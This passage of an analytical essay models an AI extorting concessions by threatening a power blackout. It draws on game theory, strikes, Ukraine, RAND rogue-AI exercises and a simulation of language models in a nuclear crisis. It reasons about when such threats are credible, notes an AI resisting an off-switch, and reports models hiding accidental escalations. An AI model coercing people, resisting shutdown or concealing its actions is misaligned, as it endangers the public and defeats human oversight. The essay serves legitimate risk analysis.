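| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 91% | 3.6 |

The less the AI minds the blackout, the more often it loses. An AI that barely minds waiting would hold out for even a slim chance of winning, so people have to give way very rarely to keep it undecided between holding out and giving way. The rate at which the AI gives way depends only on how much the blackout hurts people and how much they value winning, so it stays the same.

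Few theorists take this as a prediction. Myatt (2005) calls such an equilibrium "quirky" in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, by Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, shows that it disappears if costs vary at random during the contest and the two sides get different payoffs from quitting. A real blackout would probably meet both conditions.

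In the mixed equilibrium, the AI would also have no reason to start the blackout. It would gain 4 one time in three, an average of 1.33, and lose 0.5 a day for an average of 2.67 days, which is also 1.33. Any risk that people would find it and shut it down would make its expected loss larger than its expected gain.

### Contests that end at once

The model also has equilibria in which one side gives way immediately. If people are sure that the AI would hold out for more than four days, they should comply at once, because they would lose more by waiting for it to quit than the 4 they are protecting. If the AI is sure that people would hold out for more than eight days, it should stop at once or never begin.

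Either expectation can sustain itself, because a side that wins immediately never has to show how long it would have waited. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) also finds equilibria in between, in which one side may give way at the start and, if it doesn't, both quit at the usual rates. If people had an even chance of complying at the start, the AI would gain 2 on average by causing the blackout. Its only reason to start is therefore the hope that people will surrender quickly.

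The sceptic's test does not rule out these outcomes. Hendricks and colleagues show that every mixed equilibrium is subgame perfect, and that immediate surrender can be too, if both sides would quit at random if the contest continued. An AI that expects people to give way soon has a reason to keep the power off for another day.

An AI would never start if everybody knew its limit and knew that people could last longer. Suppose the AI must stop by day 12, when it has nothing left. From day 8 onward people would certainly hold out, since they would lose no more over the remaining four days than the 4 they stand to keep. The AI would see this and stop on day 8. But then people would hold out from day 4, so the AI would stop on day 4, and the same argument brings it back to the first day. The reasoning also applies to people if theirs is the limit that everyone knows and it comes first.

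An AI could not settle a contest by announcing that it would hold out. Maynard Smith considered a contest in which both sides declare how long they will persist and the one with the lower figure retreats, and saw that everyone would then claim to be ready to go on forever. It might also be hard to tell from either side's behavior how long it would last. Maynard Smith cited a study of Siamese fighting fish in which the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end.

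Animals can avoid the waste of a long contest by following a convention, such as letting whichever arrived first keep the territory. Maynard Smith showed that such a rule can be stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in the contest. A general belief that governments do not yield to machines might work the same way, but so might a general belief that they do.

### Not knowing the other side's limit

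In practice neither side would know how much the other could bear. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) assumes that each contestant knows what the prize is worth to itself, but only the range of values it might have for the other.

Measured in days of blackout, the prize is worth 8 days to the AI (4 divided by 0.5) and 4 days to people. If each side thinks the other's figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and both follow the same rule, then under Nalebuff and Riley's formula a side with figure *v* waits 10 × (−*v*/10 − ln(1 − *v*/10)) days. People would wait about 1.1 days and the AI about 8.1, so the AI would win. The odd result disappears, because the side that values the prize more relative to its costs now holds out longer.

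A side with a figure of 9 would wait about 14 days, by which time it would have lost more than the prize is worth to it. Each day it weighs only the next day's damage against the chance that the other side is about to quit, since it can't recover what it has already lost. Two determined sides could therefore both end up worse off than if they had given way at the start.

This is only one equilibrium of many. Nalebuff and Riley found a range of lopsided equilibria in which one side is aggressive and the other nearly always gives way quickly. Any visible difference between the sides can determine which one is aggressive. Their model has just one equilibrium if we assume a small chance that a side will never give in. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, prove that this assumption leaves a single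 equilibrium only if there is an upper limit on how much the prize could be worth. That limit would be hard to specify for an AI with unknown goals.

Where the remedy works, the outcome depends heavily on which side appears weaker. *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, by Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, finds that the weaker side can give way immediately, and that a side may count as weaker because it is more impatient. Myatt extends this to sides whose strength is hidden. In his model, the side that seems weaker quits almost at once, even if the prize is worth more to it. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that small differences have large effects and that uncertainty about a contestant tends to make it seem stronger. This would favour the AI, because people know less about its preferences than about one another's. Myatt expects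 the weaker side to leave instantly only if the chance of a side that never quits is tiny. Otherwise he expects it to leave quickly.

Whether a compromise is possible also depends on what the sides are unsure about. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, distinguish uncertainty about how much the other side minds fighting from uncertainty about how strong it is. If the sides agree on their strengths, some division is better than war for both, whatever they privately feel about its costs, but if they disagree, there may be no such division. An AI's patience is a preference, while its store of fuel is part of its strength, so evidence about the fuel might do more to make a settlement possible. Their model concerns something that can be divided freely, though, and a restriction can perhaps be divided only by lifting it for some systems and keeping it for others.

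### The Ulster strike of May 1974

In May 1974, strikers in Northern Ireland cut the electricity supply that they and their families also relied on, and the government they opposed fell within two weeks.

History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike* explains that unionists dominated Northern Ireland's parliament when Britain abolished it in March 1972. Unionists, mostly Protestant, wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, mostly Catholic, wanted a united Ireland. The two shared power in a new Executive, which took office on 1 January 1974. The Sunningdale Agreement of December 1973 also provided for a Council of Ireland, linking the province with the Republic. Many unionists, usually called loyalists, rejected both bodies. A small group of loyalist workers, the Ulster Workers' Council, demanded new elections.

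In *Fourteen May Days*, Anderson (1994) reports that one loyalist politician described the plan to the Northern Ireland Assembly on 14 May. The power stations were supplying about 725 megawatts, and the workers would cut this to about 400. Industry used less than a third of the supply, so the cut would also reach homes, farms and hospitals. He said any hardship would be the fault of the minister of commerce, John Hume, who would have to share out what was left. Anderson thinks the argument worked, since many Protestants were blaming the Executive by the end.

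The Assembly backed the Executive by 44 votes to 28 that evening, and the council called a strike for the next morning. Most people went to work, but power workers had cut output to 60% by lunchtime, and factories closed for lack of electricity. Loyalist paramilitary groups frightened other workers into leaving. The wife of one of the organisers, Bob Pagels, had no electricity in her kitchen at breakfast and thought a fuse had blown. When she realised the strike was the cause, she wondered what they were striking for.

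The strikers rationed the damage. Melaugh's day-by-day chronology, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, describes four-hour power cuts that rotated around the region. The council published lists of essential services that could carry on and issued permits for petrol. The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike* reports that an agreement between the strikers and the electricity service prevented a total shutdown at Ballylumford, the largest power station. Rationing made the strike easier for the strikers' own community to bear and meant the strikers could still threaten worse damage.

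By 20 May the stations were generating about a third of the normal supply. Hume (1974) told the Assembly the next day that electricity was the key to the crisis and that the grid was now split in two. Coolkeeragh, which supplied the west, still had about 40% of its staff, most of them Catholic. But Phoenix, in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, recounts a warning to Hume that Ballylumford would close completely if Coolkeeragh's staff were allowed to work. The army had told the Executive that it could not run the stations alone.

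On 22 May the British minister for Northern Ireland, Merlyn Rees, told Parliament that the government would not be "intimidated or blackmailed" into negotiating, according to Hansard (1974), the official record. The same day, the Executive offered to postpone parts of Sunningdale until 1977 and to shrink the Council of Ireland. The strikers refused. On 25 May the prime minister, Harold Wilson, spoke of "spongers" in a broadcast. Many Protestants took this as an insult to all of them, and some wore small sponges on their lapels the next day.

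On 27 May the army took over 21 petrol stations. The council replied that the army would now have to provide every essential service, including bread and milk, and that Ballylumford would close at midnight. Knox (1974) reports in *Stopping Ulster's clock* that senior officers had advised against taking over civil duties at all. On 28 May the chief minister, Brian Faulkner, resigned after Rees again refused to meet the strikers. His unionist colleagues also resigned, which ended the Executive. The strikers went back to work the next day.

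The Executive fell partly because nobody could replace the power workers, and partly because the pressure fell on its weakest member, Faulkner. He needed unionist voters, many of whom agreed with the strikers' aim and would lose nothing if he gave way. Rees could have talked to the strikers but never did. The strikers did not get the elections straight away, because Britain suspended the Assembly and took back control.

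The strikers' threat to close Ballylumford was easy to believe, because they had already put their own community through two weeks of power cuts. The Irish News reported an estimate that the strike may have cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and quoted a speaker who said it gave many people the impression that Protestants were "prepared to wreck" themselves. An AI would have no large community behind it, and it would face engineers working to restore the power, whereas the strikers only had to stay away from work.

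### The miners' dispute and other strikes

The example of Britain's coal miners encouraged the Ulster strikers. In November 1973 the miners stopped working overtime to press for higher pay. Coal produced most of Britain's electricity, so from January 1974 the Conservative government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The miners began a full strike in February. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election for 28 February and lost his majority, and the Labour government that replaced his gave the miners a larger pay rise than Heath's had offered.

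For most of the dispute the miners kept working and earning their basic wages, so they lost much less each day than they would have by striking. Cramton and Tracy find in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* that unions often prefer to put pressure on a firm while continuing to work. An AI that attacked only systems it did not need would be in a similar position.

The miners lost their next major strike, in 1984 and 1985. The government had built up large stocks of coal at the power stations, so there were no widespread power cuts, and the miners returned after almost a year without a settlement. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* lists similar preparations, such as a firm storing 30 days of goods or planning to hire replacements, and a union arranging strike pay. Spare transformers and stored fuel would likewise help people endure a blackout for longer, and preparing openly might discourage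 the AI from starting one.

Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared three explanations of strikes with data from Canada and the United States. In one, strikes are wars of attrition. In another, a side uses its offers to find out what the other will accept. In the third, a side holds out to show how strong it is. The explanations make different predictions about how often strikes happen, how long they last and what wages follow.

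Studies cited in *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* found that strikes last longer in business downturns, perhaps because an idle firm then loses fewer sales. The attrition model also predicts longer contests when one side loses less each day. But holding out does not reliably help. If strikes were only a way for unions to learn what firms could afford, the firms that held out longest should pay lower wages, but wages might not fall as strikes lengthen. Still, in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, Tracy (1986) studied major American contract talks from 1973 to 1977 and found some support for the view that a union's uncertainty about a firm's profits leads to strikes.

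Pay disputes are only a rough guide to a blackout, because the two sides can compromise on wages, they expect to go on working together, and the dispute rarely leaves people without heat.

### How long people hold out

People die in long power cuts. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when millions of homes lost power, and about two thirds of the victims died of cold. A blackout can also stop water pumps, dialysis machines and the refrigeration of food and medicine. The daily damage to people would therefore probably rise as a general blackout went on, instead of staying at 1.

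Ukrainians have endured repeated outages since Russia began its large-scale missile and drone attacks on their grid on 10 October 2022. In mid-November that year President Zelensky said about 10 million people were without power, and the prime minister said nearly half of the energy system was out of action. On 24 November the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Ukraine's leaders could end the suffering by meeting Russia's demands. Russia was using repeated blackouts to coerce Ukraine, and it caused them with missiles and drones, whereas the smaller attacks of 2015 and 2016 were carried out through computer networks.

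Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system did not force Ukraine to accept its terms in the winter of 2022–23. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 87% of Ukrainians opposed giving up any territory for peace in September 2022, before the campaign began, and 85% in December, at its height. In June 2024 Zelensky said that Russia had destroyed nine gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. Ukraine had still not accepted Russia's terms when an attack on 9 January 2026 left almost 6,000 apartment blocks in Kyiv without heating, about half of the city's total, according to its mayor.

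The share of people the institute found opposed to any concession had fallen to 51% by December 2024. The fall shows that willingness to hold out can change a lot over two years. It may not be due to the blackouts, since losses at the front and doubts about American support could explain it equally well.

Ukrainians also made the power cuts easier to live with. Grid operators published outage schedules, the government opened heated shelters with generators, and neighbouring countries sold electricity. Supply usually came back for at least part of the day. Much less of this would be possible in a total blackout, so Ukraine's experience is weak evidence of how a country would cope with weeks of no power anywhere.

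### What waiting would cost an AI

An AI feels no cold or hunger, and voters would not remove it from office. If it valued a result next year as much as the same result today, it might hold out far longer than any government. Suppose it expected to run for another 600 days and valued each day equally. The 6 it gets from running would then come to 0.01 a day, and a prize of 4 would make up for 400 days of doing nothing.

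Patience helps an AI only if it can keep running, and keep the power off, while it waits. If all its working copies relied on a typical site's two to four days of diesel, they would shut down when it ran out, however patient the AI was, and people who knew this could wait for that to happen.

Some AIs might value time highly. If developers were likely to replace a model within a few months, each day without computing power would use up a larger share of its remaining time. If its goals depended on work in progress, an outage might set it back by more time than the outage lasted. If other AI systems kept running elsewhere, it could fall behind them. If the AI lost 2 units of value each day and people lost 1, a prize worth 4 units would justify holding out for two days for the AI and four days for people.

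People could measure some of what determines how long an AI could bear the damage, such as its fuel, servers and number of sites, but its patience would be harder to measure. An AI that waited a long time for small rewards in tests might be patient, or it might have learned that the testers wanted it to wait.

### Which side has more at stake

In the worked example both sides stand to gain 4, but the stakes in a real dispute could be very unequal. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that this inequality explains how weak opponents had defeated much stronger powers in places such as Algeria and Vietnam. The weaker side was fighting for its survival. The stronger side's territory was never in danger, so it could not persuade its people to make unlimited sacrifices, and as the war dragged on they began to argue about whether it was worth fighting.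 The weaker side could succeed without winning battles if it held out until the stronger side lost the will to fight.

Mack's argument could favour the AI in a blackout. A government might regard the restriction as a minor rule, while the AI might have little to look forward to until it was lifted. Voters without heating would ask why a rule about computer access was worth the hardship. Mack argues that the stronger side loses through division at home, and Faulkner's Executive fell in much the same way.

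One of his conditions would be missing, though. The Americans who turned against the Vietnam War were not being bombed, whereas a blackout would reach people in their own homes. Anger at the attack could make them less willing to settle, as it did after Pearl Harbor. If that anger raised the prize's value to them from 4 to 10, the prize would be worth 10 days of blackout to them and 8 to the AI, so they would have more at stake. Ukrainians held out because they thought they were defending their country's existence, so their endurance is better evidence about threats that people see as existential than about a dispute over a rule.

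Other scholars doubt that stakes explain as much as Mack thought. Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found that the much stronger side had won about 70% of unequal conflicts since 1800, but only 45% of those since 1950. He attributed the difference mainly to strategy, since weak sides tended to win when they avoided fighting on their opponents' terms. He also pointed out that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as American leaders did over Vietnam. A government facing an AI's demand could likewise convince itself that the dispute was vital, which would make it harder to coerce but also slower to give up a losing contest.

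## Whether giving in would make people safer

People who doubt that they could outlast an AI in a blackout might still refuse its demand if they expect the blackout to come anyway. A threat works only when complying makes the harm less likely. The worked example assumes that no blackout ever follows a concession, but a real AI would have trouble offering such a strong assurance.

### The difference between two risks

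Suppose people put the chance of a blackout at *p* if they refuse and at *s* if they comply. Refusing loses them 20*p* on average. Complying loses them the 4 they concede plus 20*s*. They should therefore comply only if *p* is more than 0.2 higher than *s*. (If a blackout made the concession irrelevant, so that the two losses did not add up, a slightly smaller difference would do.)

| Chance of a blackout if people refuse | Chance if they comply | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from complying | Better choice |
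|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Comply |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 5 | 6 | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 12 | 10 | Comply |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 12 | 13 | Refuse |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 18 | 19 | Refuse |

In the last row, a blackout will very probably follow a refusal, but people should still refuse because complying would hardly protect them.

Most things that make an AI look dangerous raise both the chance that it will strike after a refusal and the chance that it will strike after a concession. When people thought the AI might value a blackout at anything from 0 to 10, they put the chance of a strike at 0.4 after a refusal and 0 after a concession, since the AI would strike after a concession only if it valued the blackout above 10. They therefore did better to comply. If the AI then does something alarming, and they come to think the value could be anything from 0 to 30, the chances rise to 0.8 and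 0.67. The AI now seems twice as likely to strike after a refusal, but conceding lowers the chance of a strike by only 0.13, so people should refuse.

Complying might also prevent the blackout but lead to another demand. If each concession had a 60% chance of leading to a further demand of the same size, and people met them all, they would lose 10 on average, the same as from an even chance of a blackout. If the chance were 80%, they would lose 20 on average, as much as in the blackout.

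### Why an AI might keep its word

In the worked example, the AI's promise is easier to believe than its threat, because causing a blackout would reduce its payoff from 10 to 0 after a concession but only from 6 to 0 after a refusal. Anyone who thinks the AI's dependence on the grid makes its threat empty should accept that the same dependence makes its promise fairly good.

Human extortionists are often less able to assure their victims that giving in will make them safer. A kidnapper who has collected the ransom may still want to kill a hostage who could identify him. Schelling imagined the kidnapper and hostage searching desperately for a way to guarantee the hostage's silence. A blackmailer can take the money and keep a copy of the photographs. An AI that had got what it demanded would have no comparable reason to cause a general blackout.

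People could also test the promise by simulating concessions instead of refusals on a copy of the model, although an AI that recognised the simulation might behave well only there. An AI that bargained with many people through many copies would have a reason to keep its promises, since breaking one could ruin its reputation with all of them. Software may also be able to prove that it has bound itself to a promise, as Hammond and colleagues suggested.

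All this supports a narrow promise, that the AI would not cause this blackout after this concession. It would still know how to cause a blackout. A kidnapper can hand over the hostage, but even if the AI described every weakness it had found in the grid, it could not easily convince people that it had left none out. Later versions of the AI also might not keep the promise, because developers can retrain a model, and an AI that altered itself might end up with different goals.

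### Goldstein's argument about bargains

The philosopher Simon Goldstein is more pessimistic. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Two sides dispute a pot of resources, and the winner of a war gets whatever the fighting does not destroy. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 40% of it on average from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. In this model, wars happen when the sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, and Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely between people and AI.

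When the two sides disagree about who would win, there may be no split that both would accept. If each side put its own chance of winning at 0.7, each would expect 0.56 from fighting, and no division of the pot gives both that much. Goldstein points out that an AI's test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a conflict, that nobody has an earlier conflict of this kind to learn from, and that developers have little insight into how a model will pursue its goals. This uncertainty would do less harm if both sides were unsure in the same way, but an AI might analyse the same evidence differently, and both sides would have reason to bluff. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that an AI could never be a real opponent, and so to be certain they would win. A government that thought this way would refuse to give in even to a real threat.

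Trust is difficult mainly because of power shifts, which are changes over time in each side's chance of winning. People can expect AI systems to grow stronger because developers keep adding data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve one another. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that a declining state is reluctant to accept a concession from a rising rival that will probably be able to take it back. In a blackout dispute, the AI's concession is its promise to leave the grid alone. A stronger AI could break that promise next year, or ask for more in return for renewing it.

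Sometimes a bargain would shift the balance of power between the parties. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, high ground that would have given a decisive advantage to whichever side held it, so no bargain over it was possible. His example for AI is an off-switch. Agreeing to one would make an AI weaker, so it would have reason to resist.

The worked example has the same problem in reverse, because the AI is asking for access to computer systems. Suppose the new access would let it keep 8 after a blackout instead of 0. After people give in, the AI has 10 and makes a second demand, also worth 4 to it. If people refuse, it loses only 2 by striking. Its critical risk is 0.67 for the second demand, compared with 0.4 for the first, so giving in once would have made the next threat more believable. If AI systems also become more independent as they become more capable, as Mohseni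 assumes, the second threat would be more believable even without the new access.

The risk of giving in therefore depends on what the AI demands. A payment to a charity would add little to its power, so people could make it without much fear of the consequences, whereas access to networks or chips would add a good deal. Dividing a concession into small parts might help because, as Schelling noted, each side can then test the other's good faith without risking much. People could lift the restriction for one system, wait a few months, and then consider the next. But the test would be weak if the AI was cooperating only until it was strong enough to stop.

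Goldstein's argument rests on an analogy with states, and he has no evidence of AI systems bargaining over anything of this size. Power might also shift the other way. After a threat, engineers could close routes into the grid, and developers could replace the model. People would then gain by stalling, and the AI would have a reason to demand a quick answer or attack while it still could. By Goldstein's logic, a weakening side is the more likely to attack early, so a threat from a weakening AI might be more dangerous than one from an AI that could safely wait. He also cites Fearon's view that rational sides may find a peaceful bargain when power shifts gradually. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability, and he would limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

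### A policy of refusing every demand

If concessions protect people so poorly, a government might decide in advance never to make one. The case for this policy depends more on how many threats it would prevent than on any single threat.

If people always complied, harmless AIs would have a reason to make threats too. In the earlier example, where one in a hundred AIs would really cause a blackout, refusing every threat was the better choice once more than about 4% of the others bluffed.

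A firm policy of not giving in would also discourage bluffs. But if only 1% of the harmless AIs still made threats, half of all threats would be real, and people would do better to comply with any single threat. As the policy reduced bluffing, people would be more tempted to make exceptions, and the exceptions would bring the bluffs back. This is why supporters want such policies fixed in advance.

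Governments have tried something similar with hostages. The United States and Britain have long refused to pay ransoms to terrorist groups, while several other European governments have reportedly paid. In 2014 Islamic State freed a number of hostages from continental Europe and murdered American and British ones. Refusing to pay harmed a few known victims, but researchers cannot easily count the people it may have spared from kidnapping, partly because kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality until afterwards. The American policy was not absolute. In the same year the United States exchanged five Taliban prisoners for a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, and defended the exchange as recovering a prisoner of war.

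An AI might doubt a government's policy for the same reason. A blackout would affect millions of voters, who could press for an exception. A private company might also have imposed the restriction, and it could quietly give in despite the government's policy. A fixed policy would not deter an AI that wanted the blackout for its own sake, or one that made threats for no strategic reason.

A strict rule against giving in can also commit people to defending a restriction they would have been willing to drop. They could reduce this problem by giving AI systems a way to ask for things without threats, including deals that developers might offer before a crisis. An AI would then do better by asking than by threatening.

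The AI would probably know about a policy of refusing its threats. Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI systems on public discussions of how to detect and counter them, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. But a policy of refusal, unlike most war plans, works better if the adversary knows about it.

### Responses that would harm people too

People could refuse more easily if they could threaten the AI in return. But their strongest responses would also harm them, so their threats have the same credibility problem as the AI's.

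Michael Vermeer of the American research organisation RAND considers three such responses in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): setting off nuclear explosions in space to create an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics on the ground; shutting down the global internet; and using specialised AI tools that would hunt down the rogue system. The paper covers only options that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatened humanity or the survival of the government.

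| Response | Would it work? | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Highly uncertain | Damage to critical infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear escalation |
| Global internet shutdown | Formidable obstacles, and unlikely to be fully effective | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Specialised AI | Speculative | The tools might themselves get out of control |

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that planning and prevention before a crisis matter more. Vermeer adds that people would have to be sure the pulse would do more damage to the AI's ability to threaten them than to their own ability to respond. These judgements are preliminary, and Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, which might be enough against an AI running at a few known sites.

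An AI could reason about such responses the way the sceptic reasons about a blackout. Suppose a drastic measure would always stop the AI but would cause people a loss of 15. Taking it would be better than refusing and waiting only if people put the chance of a blackout after a refusal above 0.75. If the measure worked only half the time, it would never be worth taking in advance. An AI that knew this would not be much deterred by the prospect of such a measure.

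If people thought the chance of a blackout would stay above 0.55 even after a concession, using the reliable measure would be better than complying. People who trusted the AI to keep a bargain would never choose something so harmful to themselves, but people who expected a blackout whether or not they complied might. So an AI that wanted a concession would have a reason to seem trustworthy as well as dangerous, and the methods that made it frightening could provoke the response it most wanted to avoid.

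People's threat to shut off the internet might be more credible as retaliation for a blackout than as a precaution. Much of the internet would already be down, so they would lose less by shutting off the rest than they would have lost by shutting it all off before the blackout.

People could also look for milder responses that matched the harm the AI had done, but Goldstein thinks these would be hard to find. Countries at war have often stopped at a coastline or refrained from using gas because each expected the other to do the same. An AI may have no cities or civilians that people could agree to spare, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published price list, which might pair each human city with a cluster of computers that people would destroy if the AI harmed that city. An AI could learn from the list what it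 would lose by causing a local outage, but only if people could find the computers and were willing to accept the damage around them.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which people could regain control, but with extreme losses, from those in which they could not. Drastic responses are worth debating only if people could regain control. If they could not, Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack. Resilience also does not require people to convince an AI that they would harm themselves.

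### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to explore how officials might respond to an AI that attacks infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players acted as senior officials on the National Security Council, which advises the American president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted about two hours and required no preparation.

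Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Everyone in the fourth group was an official, while 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts.

In the first half, the players learned of a massive cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

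The players mostly discussed who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They also found some steps that made sense in all three cases, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

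The scenario hid the attacker's identity in the first half, so the players were bound to discuss it. Their disagreement over what to do is better evidence, because it shows that a wrong guess would have been hard to reverse. In the second half, even after learning who the attacker was, the players had to guess what the agents wanted, and they asked for a better understanding of an AI's motives and a way to communicate with it. The agents demanded nothing, so the exercise cannot show whether officials would give in to an AI that made demands.

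The players also worried about the harm their own measures would do. In every run they wanted to shut down machines that the attack might reach, but they doubted that the government could do it and did not know which systems to turn off first. They asked for estimates of the side effects on the economy and society. In two runs, some players thought the danger might justify asking civilians to destroy suspect machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

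A demand would make the attacker's identity matter even more, because a concession protects people only if whoever receives it controls the danger. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance of a blackout, and an even chance that the AI claiming responsibility is really behind it. Complying would reduce the chance of a blackout to 0.2 at best, and if the AI were not behind it, people would be no safer than if they had refused. A hostile state might pose as a rogue AI to hide its role. Generous and colleagues think AI could make confident attribution impossible, partly by spreading false information about who was responsible.

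Investigators might also need more time than an extortionist allowed. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers seven games about a different scenario, in which China stirred up unrest over AI in the United States before attacking AI infrastructure. In the games, which were run between June 2025 and April 2026, players struggled to work out who was responsible and what to do about it quickly enough to be useful. If an AI set a deadline of a day or two, people would probably have to answer before they knew who was threatening them.

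## How AI models have acted when making threats

All the calculations so far, including the sceptic's, assume that an AI picks the option with the highest payoff for itself. Researchers have begun to observe how AI models behave when they make or receive threats, though almost entirely in simulations.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In 12 games the crisis had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The other nine could run to 40 turns.

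Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender through protests, conventional attacks and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Each model first announced what it intended to do, then privately chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Payne gave every move a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see.

Whenever a model made a nuclear move, even a warning, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more drastic one. Only the model that made the move knew that the change was an accident.

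| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against the other two models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Moves that roughly matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Explicit "if you do this, I will do that" threats | 34 | 241 | 10 |

Claude usually did what it had announced when its moves were mild. For moves above 200 on the scale, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. A bluffer does less than announced, so people who discounted such a model's threats as bluffs would be adjusting in the wrong direction.

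GPT-5.2 made most of the threats. In games without a deadline it rarely backed them up, so its opponents learned to ignore them. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would again hold back from nuclear weapons, but on that same turn GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack. Its record of unfulfilled threats was a poor guide to what it would do in that game.

Gemini came closest to following madman theory. It wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", but it won the fewest games. The instructions may have encouraged this approach, since they described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

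### What the 95% counts

The most widely quoted result is that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 on the scale, which stands for a limited strike with a tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapon. That doesn't mean the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. They made about 650 choices, and Payne lists only 28 at this level that were followed by another turn.

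The count may also include a few games without a nuclear strike, because two of the moves above 450 are only threats: a demand for surrender with missiles aimed at the enemy's cities (850) and a final warning (950). Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before either had used a nuclear weapon. The paper also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but a signal can be as mild as saying that nuclear weapons are "under consideration".

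In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which are aimed at the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less severe action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

### Backing down, conceding and accidents

After a nuclear move of any kind, the opponent chose a milder move on the next turn 25% of the time. After moves at 450 or above, Payne reports 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix, a difference of about one case. Payne's summary for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), applies the 25% figure to tactical strikes, but in the paper it covers all nuclear moves, including warnings.

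The explicit threats did about as well. The opponent chose a milder move after 77 of 285 (27%) and held steady or escalated after the rest. Payne concludes that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance, but the paper doesn't report how often opponents chose a milder move when nobody had made a threat. The 27% is therefore not enough to tell whether threats made opponents more likely to back down, less likely, or neither.

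Eight of the 30 moves involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing, though a losing model might fight less fiercely. The most accommodating move any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, 46 times in all. The prompts suggested telling the opponent when a move had been an accident, but no model did, and some planned to profit from the misunderstanding. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which was a reasonable guess for any single move, since at most 15% of nuclear moves were supposed to go wrong. This misreading is still a problem for brinkmanship. If people interpreted a spreading power failure the same way, they would think the AI had already carried out its threat, and they would have less reason to think that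 a concession could still prevent the blackout.

### What the game rewarded

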